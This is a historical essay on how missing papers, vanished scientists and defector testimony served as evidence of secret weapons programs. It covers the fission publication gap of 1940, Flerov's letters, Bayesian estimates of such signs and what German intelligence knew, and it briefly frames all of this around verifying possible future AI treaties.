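# Missing papers, vanished scientists and defectors as signs of secret weapons programs, and what survives of them when AI systems do the research

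## What can an outsider infer from missing papers and missing scientists?

A covert program is a state project whose existence, purpose or scale the state hides from other states. The best-known examples are weapons programs, including the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States the first atomic bombs in 1945, and later nuclear or biological programs in the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa. Governments trying to find such programs looked for factories, imports and test explosions. They also looked at people, because a weapons program takes scientists out of universities and journals, and occasionally one of them leaves the program and talks about it. A personnel signal is any outward sign of a program that comes from its people (silence, absence, recruitment, travel or testimony).

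If states ever agree to limit the most capable AI systems, missing papers and missing scientists could help outsiders detect a state that secretly breaks the agreement. But that state might do most of its secret research with AI systems, which have no colleagues to notice their absence. How much that would matter depends on how much these signals revealed when people did the research.

In the simplest case, an outsider infers a secret program from a drop in scientists' public activity. Such a program needs scarce experts, who published, taught, went to conferences and answered letters before they joined. When they join, some of that stops, and anyone who had been following the field can see the gap.

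Each step can fail. For example, how scarce the necessary experts are depends on the weapon. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, found that a nuclear program needs many kinds of expertise and people who can combine them, whereas industrial microbiologists and organic chemists are widely available. A state that moves fifty microbiologists into weapons work therefore leaves a much smaller gap for outsiders to notice than one that moves fifty nuclear physicists.

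Nuclear physics before the war was unusually open, so an outsider could see when its output of papers fell below the normal level. Even scientists who worried about the consequences of their discoveries traditionally found secrecy abhorrent, according to an article in Physics Today (1976). *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a history of reactions to the discovery, records that when news of uranium fission spread in 1939, it was common knowledge that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, argued for military work on atomic energy on the basis of recent research, most of it published abroad.

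### Silence, disappearance and testimony

Publication silence is a fall or stop in open papers on a subject, or by a person, where an outsider would have expected papers. Judging how many papers to expect is hard. A country with three physicists and no fission papers, for example, has not gone silent, because no one would have expected any. Moodie, Loeb and colleagues (2008), in *Good Bugs, Bad Bugs*, proposed eight indicators of covert biological weapons research. One is the number of publications compared with the number of scientists, which at least gives the analyst a baseline for measuring a shortfall. *Technical Aspects of Biological Weapon Proliferation*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, warns against "mirror-imaging", the habit of judging other countries by American standards. For that reason, a country's journals are best compared with what the same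 country published in the past.

Missing papers can show an outsider that something has changed and roughly in what subject, because whoever withholds them has to choose which topics to withhold. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed such a gap in foreign journals in 1942. But missing papers do not reveal how far the work has got, and they indicate only a country or a group of laboratories, not a specific building.

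Disappearance is a scientist's withdrawal from usual jobs, conferences, addresses and correspondence, whether or not the scientist comes to any harm. It is most informative when an outsider knows which specialists have gone. One absent nuclear physicist could be doing almost anything, but if nuclear physicists, metallurgists and explosives specialists all leave their jobs in the same few months, that suggests a bomb more than a power station. Disappearance can also reveal a project's location if the outsider learns that several of the missing scientists now collect their mail in the same remote town. It reveals little more about progress than missing papers do, though a later wave of disappearances among engineers would suggest that the project had moved from the laboratory to the plant.

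Testimony comes from insiders. A defector leaves a state's control and tells another state what he or she knows, and a whistleblower reports a violation, with or without leaving the country. Testimony is the only one of the three signs that can reveal all at once that a program exists, what it makes, how far it has got and where it is, but it is also the only one that can be a lie. Secret programs divide their work so that few people see much of it, and a witness may fill in the rest with guesses. Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst, wrote in *A Theorem for Prediction* that by 1962 more than 200 reports from agents and refugees had placed missiles in Cuba, and aerial photography had confirmed none of them. Later that year the Soviet Union did ship missiles there.

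### Why a bomb takes so many people

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron strikes a heavy nucleus and splits it, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. This chain reaction produces an explosion only if the bomb contains a minimum amount of the right material, called the critical mass, and brings it together quickly and precisely enough.

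A nuclear bomb can use either of two materials. One is uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Raising that share, called enrichment, is laborious because uranium-235 is chemically almost identical to the much more common uranium-238. Most methods therefore sort the atoms by a very slight difference in mass and must repeat the sorting many times. The other material is plutonium. A reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, and a separate chemical plant then has to extract it from the intensely radioactive fuel.

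Either way, the material is the hardest part. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, calls designing and assembling a bomb relatively simple. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the cheapest open route to one bomb a year would cost about $200 million, and that a larger clandestine program would cost 10 to 50 times as much, with no assurance that it would succeed or stay hidden. The Manhattan Project employed more than 125,000 people at over 30 sites, according to lecture notes by Kaiser, a historian of physics, and it drew on metallurgy, chemistry, ballistics, ordnance, electrical engineering, and experimental and theoretical physics.

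Most of those 125,000 had never published anything, so journal readers could not have noticed their absence. Scientists were a small fraction of them, but they came from many fields at once, which makes their disappearance a useful sign. A program that large also gives an outsider plenty to look for besides people. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the production of bomb material offers the best chance of detecting a secret program, but conceded that Western intelligence had missed a large part of Iraq's. It also expected modern centrifuges, which enrich uranium in fast-spinning cylinders, to allow smaller plants that would be harder to detect from a distance. As plants shrink, outsiders have to rely more on signs from people.

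### Intelligence gathering and inspection

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others keep it. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say that good methods should give reliable warning before the cheat gains a meaningful advantage. They separate methods that a state can use without the suspect's approval, such as satellites, from those that need access, such as inspections. Nuclear verification uses both. States declare their nuclear sites and materials, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit to measure, count and take samples. Inspectors with the right to enter a building can establish facts that other governments will accept, but they have to know which building to enter. According to Baker, the early inspection system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to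 find undeclared ones; to find those, the agency depends heavily on voluntary tips from national intelligence services, which have spies and satellites. Personnel signals belong with this intelligence, since nobody needs permission to count papers or listen to a defector. They usually give a reason to look harder at a place, which is also all that Moodie and colleagues ask of their indicators.

### How much a sign is worth

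Suppose the papers have stopped. How much more should an outsider now believe in a program? Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, answers this, and the CIA sponsored trials of it in the 1960s. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, uses a version that needs only multiplication. With the quantities written out for a secret program, it is:

$$\text{revised odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\text{probability of the sign if there is a program}}{\text{probability of the sign if there is none}}$$

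The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Odds are another way of expressing probability, so a probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. Zlotnick's example is a report of foreign troops moving to a border. If the analyst thinks such a move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it isn't, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. If the move is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however alarming the report looks. Heuer (1999) gives CIA analysts similar advice in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, where he tells them to delete evidence that can't help distinguish between explanations.

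The numbers in this example are invented. An outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain country has a secret program. Papers on the relevant subject stop appearing in 80% of countries that have a program and in 20% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such countries, 50 would have programs, and papers would stop appearing in 40 of them. Papers would also stop appearing in 190 of the 950 countries without programs. So of the 230 countries where papers stopped appearing, 40 would have programs, or about 17%. The formula gives the same answer, since odds of 1 to 19, multiplied by 4, are 4 to 19.

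Silence therefore more than triples the probability of a program, but an outsider who announced one on that evidence would still be wrong about five times in six. Keeping the prior at 5% and changing the other two percentages shows where the inference is weak.

| Silence if there is a program | Silence if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a program after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
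| 80% | 20% | 4 | 17% |
| 100% | 20% | 5 | 21% |
| 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 7% |
| 80% | 2% | 40 | 68% |

When papers on a subject stop appearing, the strength of that evidence for a secret program depends mostly on how often papers stop for innocent reasons. If this happens often, an outsider can infer little from missing papers, even if every secret program censors its work perfectly. Accounts of secret programs almost never say how often it happens, because nobody writes about the gaps that turned out to mean nothing.

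The rule also applies when papers keep appearing. With the original figures, the probability then falls from 5% to a little over 1%. That holds only if a state with a secret program is not publishing harmless papers to keep up appearances.

Silence and disappearance together are stronger evidence than either alone, but often by less than they seem, because the two are rarely independent. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 4, together they would multiply the odds by 16 and raise the 5% to 46%. But a physicist who leaves for secret work of any kind also stops publishing, so an outsider who counts both signs is largely counting one event twice. In the CIA's 1967 trial, which replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, Zlotnick treated several reports of the same event as a single item for much this reason.

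Testimony also needs a correction for the chance that the report is false. In the trial, a hint of new Cuban capabilities had a ratio of 1.5, but the analyst rated its reliability at one half, which cut the ratio to about 1.2. This correction can become circular, because an analyst who doubts that Moscow would send missiles will doubt the refugee who claims to have seen them, and will then count that doubt as if it were a fact about the refugee.

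The trial started from odds of 10 to 1 against missiles in January 1962. The evidence brought these down to 3 to 1 against by mid-September and to even by early October. This is less impressive than it looks, because the exercise took place five years after everyone knew the answer. Zlotnick also noticed that the evidence, though plentiful, covered few separate subjects, so the starting odds still strongly influenced the result. Personnel signals have the same problem. There are few of them, so the starting odds matter a great deal, and nobody has a well-grounded figure for how many countries are hiding a program at any given time.

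### Innocent causes

Journals can empty just as much when a country has no secret weapons program. The most important cause is other war work. Physicists in a country at war leave to build radar, mines and fuses, and they don't publish that work either. Censorship also spreads beyond the subjects that need it. A wartime item in TIME reported "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, for fear of helping the enemy even indirectly. The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one, and other journals were thinning too. A foreign reader who saw only that physics had shrunk could have inferred that America was at war, which was already public, but not that it had a secret weapons program.

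Zlotnick describes how this kind of background weakens evidence. By the time troops reach a border, earlier threats have usually ruled out the possibility that nothing is going on. The remaining explanations are invasion and heavy pressure short of invasion, and troops fit both almost equally well, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1. Similarly, a fall in publications that would be strange in peacetime is almost worthless as evidence in wartime, when an outsider already expects every physicist to be busy with something secret.

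Political purges remove scientists whatever they are working on, and observers abroad may be unable for years to tell an arrested physicist from a recruited one. Illness, age and family troubles end careers without any notice in a journal. Research fashions change, and a subject that fills the journals one year can be dull or exhausted three years later. Companies also withhold results to protect their profits, as AI companies do now.

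These causes leave different patterns, which an outsider who knows the field can use. Wartime secrecy reduces publication in many subjects at once. Illness stops one person's papers while colleagues keep publishing. When a subject goes out of fashion, its authors publish on something else. A weapons program would more likely produce a narrow gap: papers on one subject stop, several of its leading authors stop publishing altogether, and neighbouring subjects continue as before. Innocent causes should rarely produce such a gap, so finding one would move the outsider towards the bottom row of the table.

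But the outsider has to say in advance which gap would count. Someone who follows 200 subjects, each with a 2% chance that papers will stop appearing for innocent reasons, should expect four such gaps, and after the fact each will look narrow and well defined. It will also be easy to invent a story to explain any of them. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, warns that working out a detailed scenario makes an event seem more probable, even though it adds no evidence.

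## Did the missing fission papers give away the Manhattan Project?

Probably the best-known gap in scientific publishing opened in the summer of 1940, when papers on uranium fission stopped appearing in American journals. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist then serving in the military, noticed the gap, correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942. But Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on the atomic bomb about six months earlier, and the US Army did not set up the Manhattan Project until the summer of 1942, two years after the gap began.

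### Szilard's pact

American physicists created the gap themselves, on the second attempt. The first was by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England in 1933 and had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions ever since. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected him of wanting money because he had taken out a patent.

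News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. Fission could sustain a chain reaction only if it released enough neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, doubted that it did, and when Szilard asked him to keep fission work secret he answered "Nuts!" Szilard guessed that Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris was working on the same question. On 2 February he wrote to Joliot, warning him about bombs and saying that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own fission work, but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

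The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to go with the majority and asked the journal to wait.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the terms of a pact to Paris. Physicists would go on sending papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, John Tate, joined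 in. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along.

Joliot refused the pact. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he thought a bomb was many years away. He was right about the bombs physicists then imagined, which needed tons of natural uranium. If his group withheld its results and others didn't, it might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The pact also seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. An American news release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery, so the secret appeared to be out already. Szilard cabled that the Washington results were harmless. Joliot replied that he would publish, and Columbia released its papers too.

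On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them, George Thomson, decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry, and two other scientists independently wrote to the War Office. Weart thinks the paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. The estimate therefore helped to start at least two government programs, and no one has shown that the silence that came later did as much.

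### Which papers stopped

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of even remote military interest. Physicists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were neutral, kept publishing almost as before.

Szilard kept trying. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* not to print his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. The government's uranium committee did not help him. At its meeting that month, an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

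The most valuable result they withheld that spring was Fermi and Anderson's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. That made carbon a suitable moderator, the material a reactor running on natural uranium needs to slow neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value, and Fermi lost his temper, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, asked him to. German scientists made their own measurement later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned instead to deuterium, a rare heavy form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

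Weart writes that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and a stronger claim is hard to support. The American value would have exposed the German mistake, but nobody knows whether Germany would have found the large amounts of uranium, money and time that a reactor also takes. The French, and later the British, had also settled on deuterium. Accounts of the Soviet side differ. According to Weart, Soviet scientists did not at first seriously consider carbon. Дьяков and Гуревич (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad institute where Flerov worked, credit his teacher Igor Kurchatov with the idea of a graphite reactor in 1940. But they also quote a talk from that November in which Kurchatov assessed the prospects of uranium with heavy water, which contains deuterium.

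No foreign reader could have noticed that the carbon value was missing, since nobody outside Columbia knew that Fermi and Anderson had measured it. The same was true of a paper that Louis Turner of Princeton sent to Szilard in late May. Turner argued that bombarding the common isotope uranium-238 with neutrons in a reactor would turn it by steps into a new element that should also undergo fission. Physicists later named that element plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

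Then the *Physical Review* of 15 June 1940 carried a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and observed neptunium, the first step in Turner's sequence. They had not held the letter back because they had not connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested, and the protests helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just become chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. On his own initiative, Breit asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed each paper round by post, then either released it as harmless or held it back and showed it to a limited number of researchers. He told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley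 laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier. But France was falling, and within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission without any government involvement.

Few papers were withheld. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) reports that in March 1946 Tate sent to print 18 letters and articles that their authors had held back during the war. Two of them, which the Berkeley group had submitted in January and March 1941, reported the discovery of plutonium and appeared in April 1946. According to Bernstein in *Secrets*, the journal printed a related plutonium letter with a note that the letter's authors had "voluntarily withheld" it and had since cut it to meet secrecy rules. APS News credits the journal's editors with the censorship, and Weart credits Breit. Both had a part, since Breit's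 plan needed the editors' agreement.

Eighteen missing papers over five years would hardly change a journal's overall output. Many more were never written, because their likely authors had moved to secret work. Even so, only someone who followed fission closely would have known which papers to expect.

### What Flerov saw and what he wrote

Flerov followed it more closely than almost anyone in the Soviet Union. Before the war he and a colleague had tried to start a chain reaction in uranium. They failed, but the attempt let them estimate the number of neutrons released per fission, according to *Georgy Nikolaevich FLEROV*, a biography from JINR, the nuclear institute he later helped to found. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron striking it. When they took the neutron source away, their detector still registered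 about six events an hour. To rule out cosmic rays, they repeated the measurement in a tunnel of the Moscow metro.

The army called Flerov up in August 1941 and sent him to train as an aircraft engineer. In December he got leave to go to Kazan, where he told leading members of the Academy of Sciences that a bomb was possible. They listened with interest but made no decision.

The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had worked out with Otto Frisch in 1940 that a uranium-235 bomb was feasible, reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1995. By his account, Flerov had already failed to convince his colleagues and officials when he discovered that American journals were carrying no new papers on nuclear physics, which made him more determined. Flerov was therefore already campaigning for a Soviet bomb when the missing papers gave him another argument.

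Popular versions of the story are less precise. Scientific Russia, a popular-science outlet, says Flerov came across foreign magazines by accident in 1942 and found every article on nuclear subjects gone, along with any new work by their authors. "Every article" is probably too strong, because Breit's committee let harmless papers through. "Foreign" also obscures the most important detail, the difference between British and American journals. The gap in British journals revealed little because it began in September 1939, when Britain went to war and its physicists stopped publishing anything of military interest. The gap in American papers on fission was much stranger because it began while the United States was at peace.

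Accounts also differ on how long the gap was. The letter on neptunium appeared in June 1940, and the *Physical Review* printed Flerov and Petrzhak's own announcement of spontaneous fission in July. Дьяков and Гуревич likewise date the end of open publication on uranium to the middle of 1940. By April 1942 the gap was about 21 months old. Dating it from the outbreak of war in Europe makes it some ten months too long, and dating it from Pearl Harbor makes it nearly a year and a half too short. Even physicists misremembered when it began. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes the chairman of an American physics department who wrote in 1946 that free research in nuclear physics had "ceased abruptly in 1941".

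Flerov wrote several letters, which retellings often merge into one. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes two of them. He sent Kurchatov pages of calculations for a chain reaction driven by fast neutrons, with a sketch of a bomb that would fire one piece of material into another. When Kurchatov did not answer, Flerov wrote to Stalin, proposed a meeting on nuclear research, and warned that once the West had a bomb there would be no time to decide who was to blame for abandoning the work. He also wrote to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, the small body that ran the Soviet war effort. Flerov argued in that letter that the first state to build a bomb could dictate terms to the world, and complained of six months of idleness.

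It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw Flerov's letter to him, and nobody has established what became of the originals of the letters to the government. Kurchatov and Kaftanov both later confirmed that the other two letters arrived. According to Дьяков and Гуревич, Kurchatov included Flerov's bomb design in one of his first reports to the government as head of the new nuclear laboratory. That is the clearest trace any of the letters left, and it came from Flerov's physics. The museum's profile does not mention the journals.

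### How good was the inference?

Flerov concluded from the missing papers that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 they did. But a Soviet analyst who inferred a large American bomb program in the autumn of 1940, soon after the papers stopped appearing, would have been wrong. That summer the government's uranium committee was doing almost nothing, and a few university physicists were censoring papers on their own initiative. They did so because they feared what a bomb could do, and the papers would have stopped just as completely if Washington had never decided to build one.

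The Soviet Union itself shows how easily fission papers could disappear without a weapons program. Its nuclear research nearly stopped after the German invasion in June 1941, because most of its physicists had left for other war work. The theorists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton published the first half of a survey of fission in 1941, but the second half, which contained a sound estimate of the critical mass, did not appear until 1983. An American who looked for Soviet fission papers in early 1942 would have found a gap much like the one Flerov found, and could have inferred a secret bomb program as he did, although the Soviet Union had none at the time.

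By then, less American physics of any kind was being published. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had shrunk, and attributed this to a lack of new research that wasn't secret. After Pearl Harbor, therefore, missing fission papers alone had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. The issues from mid-1940 to late 1941 were better evidence, because America was still at peace and a reader could check whether papers on neighbouring subjects were appearing as usual. It is not known whether Flerov made that comparison.

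The same item in TIME contained a stronger clue than any missing paper. It reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, including further work on a half-built 4,900-ton cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles to bombard nuclei. An agent could learn both the place and the subject of the secret research just by reading the magazine. From 1943, according to Wellerstein, the US Office of Censorship screened American periodicals for details about atom smashing and atomic energy. Compliance was voluntary, and prosecuting an editor would have drawn more attention to a leak than ignoring it.

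Wellerstein describes this as a problem that troubled the Manhattan Project from its early days, because specifying which facts must stay secret gives part of the secret away. The clearest example came in 1946, when nine Pennsylvania physicists who had never worked on the bomb wrote a book about it from published sources. They had worked out that a spherical implosion could set off a bomb, a fact that was still secret. The director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised that censors could ask them to drop the whole discussion of how to assemble a bomb, but could hardly ask for smaller cuts without confirming which part mattered. Breit had faced a similar choice in 1940. By asking for every paper relating to fission, he avoided telling editors which results were dangerous, but he also left a gap large enough for a specialist abroad to notice. The secrecy over the carbon value left no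 visible gap because it covered a single number.

Herbert York, an American physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, claimed that the Soviets also noticed that no American responded to the 1940 paper on spontaneous fission. In principle, this would be a better sign of secret work than a general decline in fission papers. The 1940 paper announced a new kind of radioactive decay in the leading American journal, so a reader could have predicted that attempts to confirm it would follow.

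However, this claim deserves little weight for several reasons. The experiment was hard to repeat. Even with an unusually sensitive detector, which had up to 6,000 square centimetres of uranium layers, Flerov and Petrzhak counted only a few events an hour. Their paper also came out within weeks of Breit's first letters to editors, so any American reply would have gone to his committee. The missing reply and the missing fission papers would then have had the same cause and should count as one sign. Neither the Leningrad institute's history nor Peierls's summary of Holloway mentions the missing reply among the things that prompted the Soviet government to act. Flerov may well have noticed it, since most authors look for responses to their work, but that alone would not have alerted Moscow.

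### What Soviet intelligence already had

While Flerov was training as an engineer, Soviet intelligence had much better evidence than a gap in the journals. In 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, reported that an atomic bomb was feasible. By October of that year, Soviet foreign intelligence had the text of one of the committee's two reports, which assessed the military use of atomic energy and recommended how to go about the work. Holloway thinks the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents known as the Cambridge Five. The Soviets had also learned of a German nuclear project.

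So before Flerov wrote his letter, the Soviet state already knew that British scientists considered a bomb possible, and why. His letter could add that American scientists had stopped publishing on fission.

Russian commemorative accounts nevertheless give Flerov's letter to Kaftanov the decisive role, and the dates partly support them. Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942, the government took its first decisions on atomic work in May, and on 5 June a commission recalled him from the army, at first only until the end of the year. (Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* puts the recall in 1943.) Kaftanov was also a receptive reader. He understood the subject because he had visited the Berlin laboratory where Otto Hahn discovered fission, during the brief friendship between Stalin and Hitler. In September he and Abram Ioffe, the director of the Leningrad institute,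 proposed that the State Defence Committee restart nuclear research, and an order followed on the 28th. But part of this story depends on Kaftanov's memoirs, and he had every reason to remember his role as important.

Flerov was also one of several scientists who wrote to the authorities. Maslov had urged military work on atomic energy in February 1941, in what the archive describes as one final attempt, and the physicist Vadim Shpinel made similar appeals. Their letters did not produce a program. The obvious difference in 1942 was that the government also had stolen documents. But Moscow had held the British report since October 1941 and did nothing about a bomb for months, with the German army deep inside the country. Perhaps the government needed both the warning and the documents, or perhaps it would have acted on the intelligence alone once the military position allowed. The archive's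 summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, credits scientists and spies together with prodding Stalin into a small program in late 1942 and early 1943.

The missing papers could have given the Soviets an independent check on their spies' reports, which Beria feared the British had planted to mislead him. Flerov knew nothing of those reports and had concluded from public journals that the Americans were hiding nuclear work. A gap in the *Physical Review* would have been harder to fake than a document, because it required the cooperation of physicists all over America rather than one forger. When Stalin's officials consulted scientists in 1942, they kept the intelligence from them, so the scientists' opinions were independent of it. But there is no sign that anyone in the government used Flerov's point about the journals to check the spies' reports.

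Peierls judged it unclear whether the letter to Stalin would have made a difference by itself, and the evidence doesn't show much more than that. The campaign more clearly helped Flerov's own career. By August 1942 he was back on the staff of the Leningrad institute, and a year later he was one of the first eleven members of Kurchatov's laboratory. The laboratory made slow progress because it lacked uranium and equipment. Stalin ordered a crash program only in August 1945, after the Americans dropped the bomb on Hiroshima.

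## What did the movements of physicists reveal during the war?

The physicists who built the American bomb stopped publishing, and from the spring of 1943 many of them moved to Los Alamos in New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project had set up its weapons laboratory. A few people around them noticed, but there is no good evidence that German intelligence did. Rudolf Peierls, who had helped to show that a bomb was feasible, concluded from published lecture lists that most German physicists had not moved and that Germany had no crash program. He was right, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, continued to allow for the possibility of a German bomb until the war in Europe was nearly over.

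### Departures for New Mexico

Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish mathematician at the University of Wisconsin, saw several colleagues leave for war jobs that they would not describe. As writers usually retell the story from his memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician*, Ulam was then invited to join a project near Santa Fe, borrowed a guidebook to New Mexico from the library, and found his missing colleagues' names on the checkout slip. He published this recollection decades later, and even if he remembered it exactly, he opened the right book only because someone had told him where he was going. A spy without that tip would have had to search the guidebooks to 48 states, and the slip still would not have shown why the scientists had gone to New Mexico.

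There is less evidence for a similar story about John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science-Fiction*, a magazine that many bomb scientists read. During the war he supposedly noticed that many subscribers were changing their addresses to one post-office box in Santa Fe, which handled the mail for Los Alamos. Hackaday's *Predicting The A-Bomb* (2024) calls this a rumour. In the Straight Dope message board thread *John W. Campbell and his Los Alamos Subscribers*, a writer preparing an article on wartime atomic fiction looked for a first-hand source and found none. In some versions the subscribers move to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, and in others Campbell tracks them with pins on a map. One forum member remembered the novelist Isaac Asimov telling it in 1974 as a story about newsstand orders. A man working on a book about Campbell thought the story was apocryphal.

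Campbell gave the *New Yorker* an interview about atomic weapons in August 1945, when he no longer had any reason to keep quiet. A contributor to the same thread had the article and found nothing in it about subscribers. By 1949 magazines were reporting that *Astounding* sold unusually well at Oak Ridge, but those reports show only who read it, not what Campbell deduced during the war.

Campbell hardly needed his subscribers to suspect an atomic program. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, describes an article that Campbell published in July 1941, almost two years before Los Alamos opened. Campbell observed that American scientists had stopped talking about fission, claimed that the government was actively supporting atomic research, and pictured Harold Urey and Ernest Lawrence as two of the scientists involved. He was right, but Wellerstein thinks this was just a good guess, since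 Urey was known for separating isotopes and Lawrence for his cyclotrons. Campbell also placed Niels Bohr at Princeton when Bohr was still in occupied Denmark, so even an enthusiast who followed the subject closely could be wrong about where a leading theorist was.

Campbell did attract the attention of the security services, but for a different reason. In early 1944 he published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb. *The Astounding Investigation* (Berger, 1984) uses the security files to reconstruct the investigation that followed, which included a watch on Cartmill's mailbox. According to *Beyond “Deadline”* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017), the agents established that Cartmill had taken his physics from Campbell's letters, and two other men they questioned said the information was publicly available.

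The same article describes *The Last Secret*, a thriller that came out at about the same time. One of its characters says that 1,600 or 1,700 physicists are working on atomic energy in laboratories across the United States. Nobody knows how the author learned that so many physicists had left their universities, or whether he made it up.

Railway staff could notice departures too. Richard Feynman told a story about leaving Princeton for Los Alamos, in which his colleagues travelled from other stations while their equipment was shipped through Princeton. When Feynman arrived at the Princeton station, the stationmaster remarked that all the equipment must be for him. This is another recollection, and Feynman may have embellished it in retelling.

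A newspaper column provides firmer evidence, because anyone could read it at the time, and a German agent could have learned more from it than from library slips. Jack Raper wrote it for the *Cleveland Press* of 13 March 1944, just after a holiday in New Mexico. The column, which Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog reproduces, described a closed city called Los Alamos with 5,000 to 6,000 residents, directed by a "2nd Einstein".

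### What German intelligence noticed

Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, found little sign that anyone in Germany put these clues together. Much of his evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German nuclear scientists after the war and secretly recorded their conversations. Most of those who spoke reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German program, at first thought the bomb had nothing to do with atoms.

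The scientists then tried to remember what they had known about American work. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had worked closely with Heisenberg, recalled that a man named van der Grinten had written to him in 1940 that he was separating isotopes with General Electric. Van der Grinten wasn't very good, Weizsäcker added, but the Americans' use of him showed that they were working on it. The letter predated the Manhattan Project, and nobody mentioned a later one.

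The recordings have gaps. Kurt Diebner, who ran the other main German research group, said almost nothing, and some of the scientists may have suspected the microphones. A message from early 1945 is better evidence because its senders didn't know that Americans were reading it. The FBI was operating a radio station that German intelligence believed to be its own, and Germany sent it a list of questions about atomic research. The Germans asked where the Americans were making heavy water, which laboratories handled large quantities of uranium, and how workers shielded themselves from neutrons. Someone building a small reactor would ask these questions. None was about enrichment or where any particular physicist had gone. By then the United States was running huge reactors in Washington State that used graphite instead of heavy water.

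Germany was well placed to ask where physicists had gone, because many of those at Los Alamos had studied or taught in German universities before they fled. Otto Hahn, the discoverer of fission, wrote in 1964 that he and his colleagues had naturally inferred secret work abroad when the papers stopped, but that none of them had believed anyone could finish a bomb during the war. If Hahn remembered correctly, the Germans drew the same conclusion as Flerov but saw no reason to act on it.

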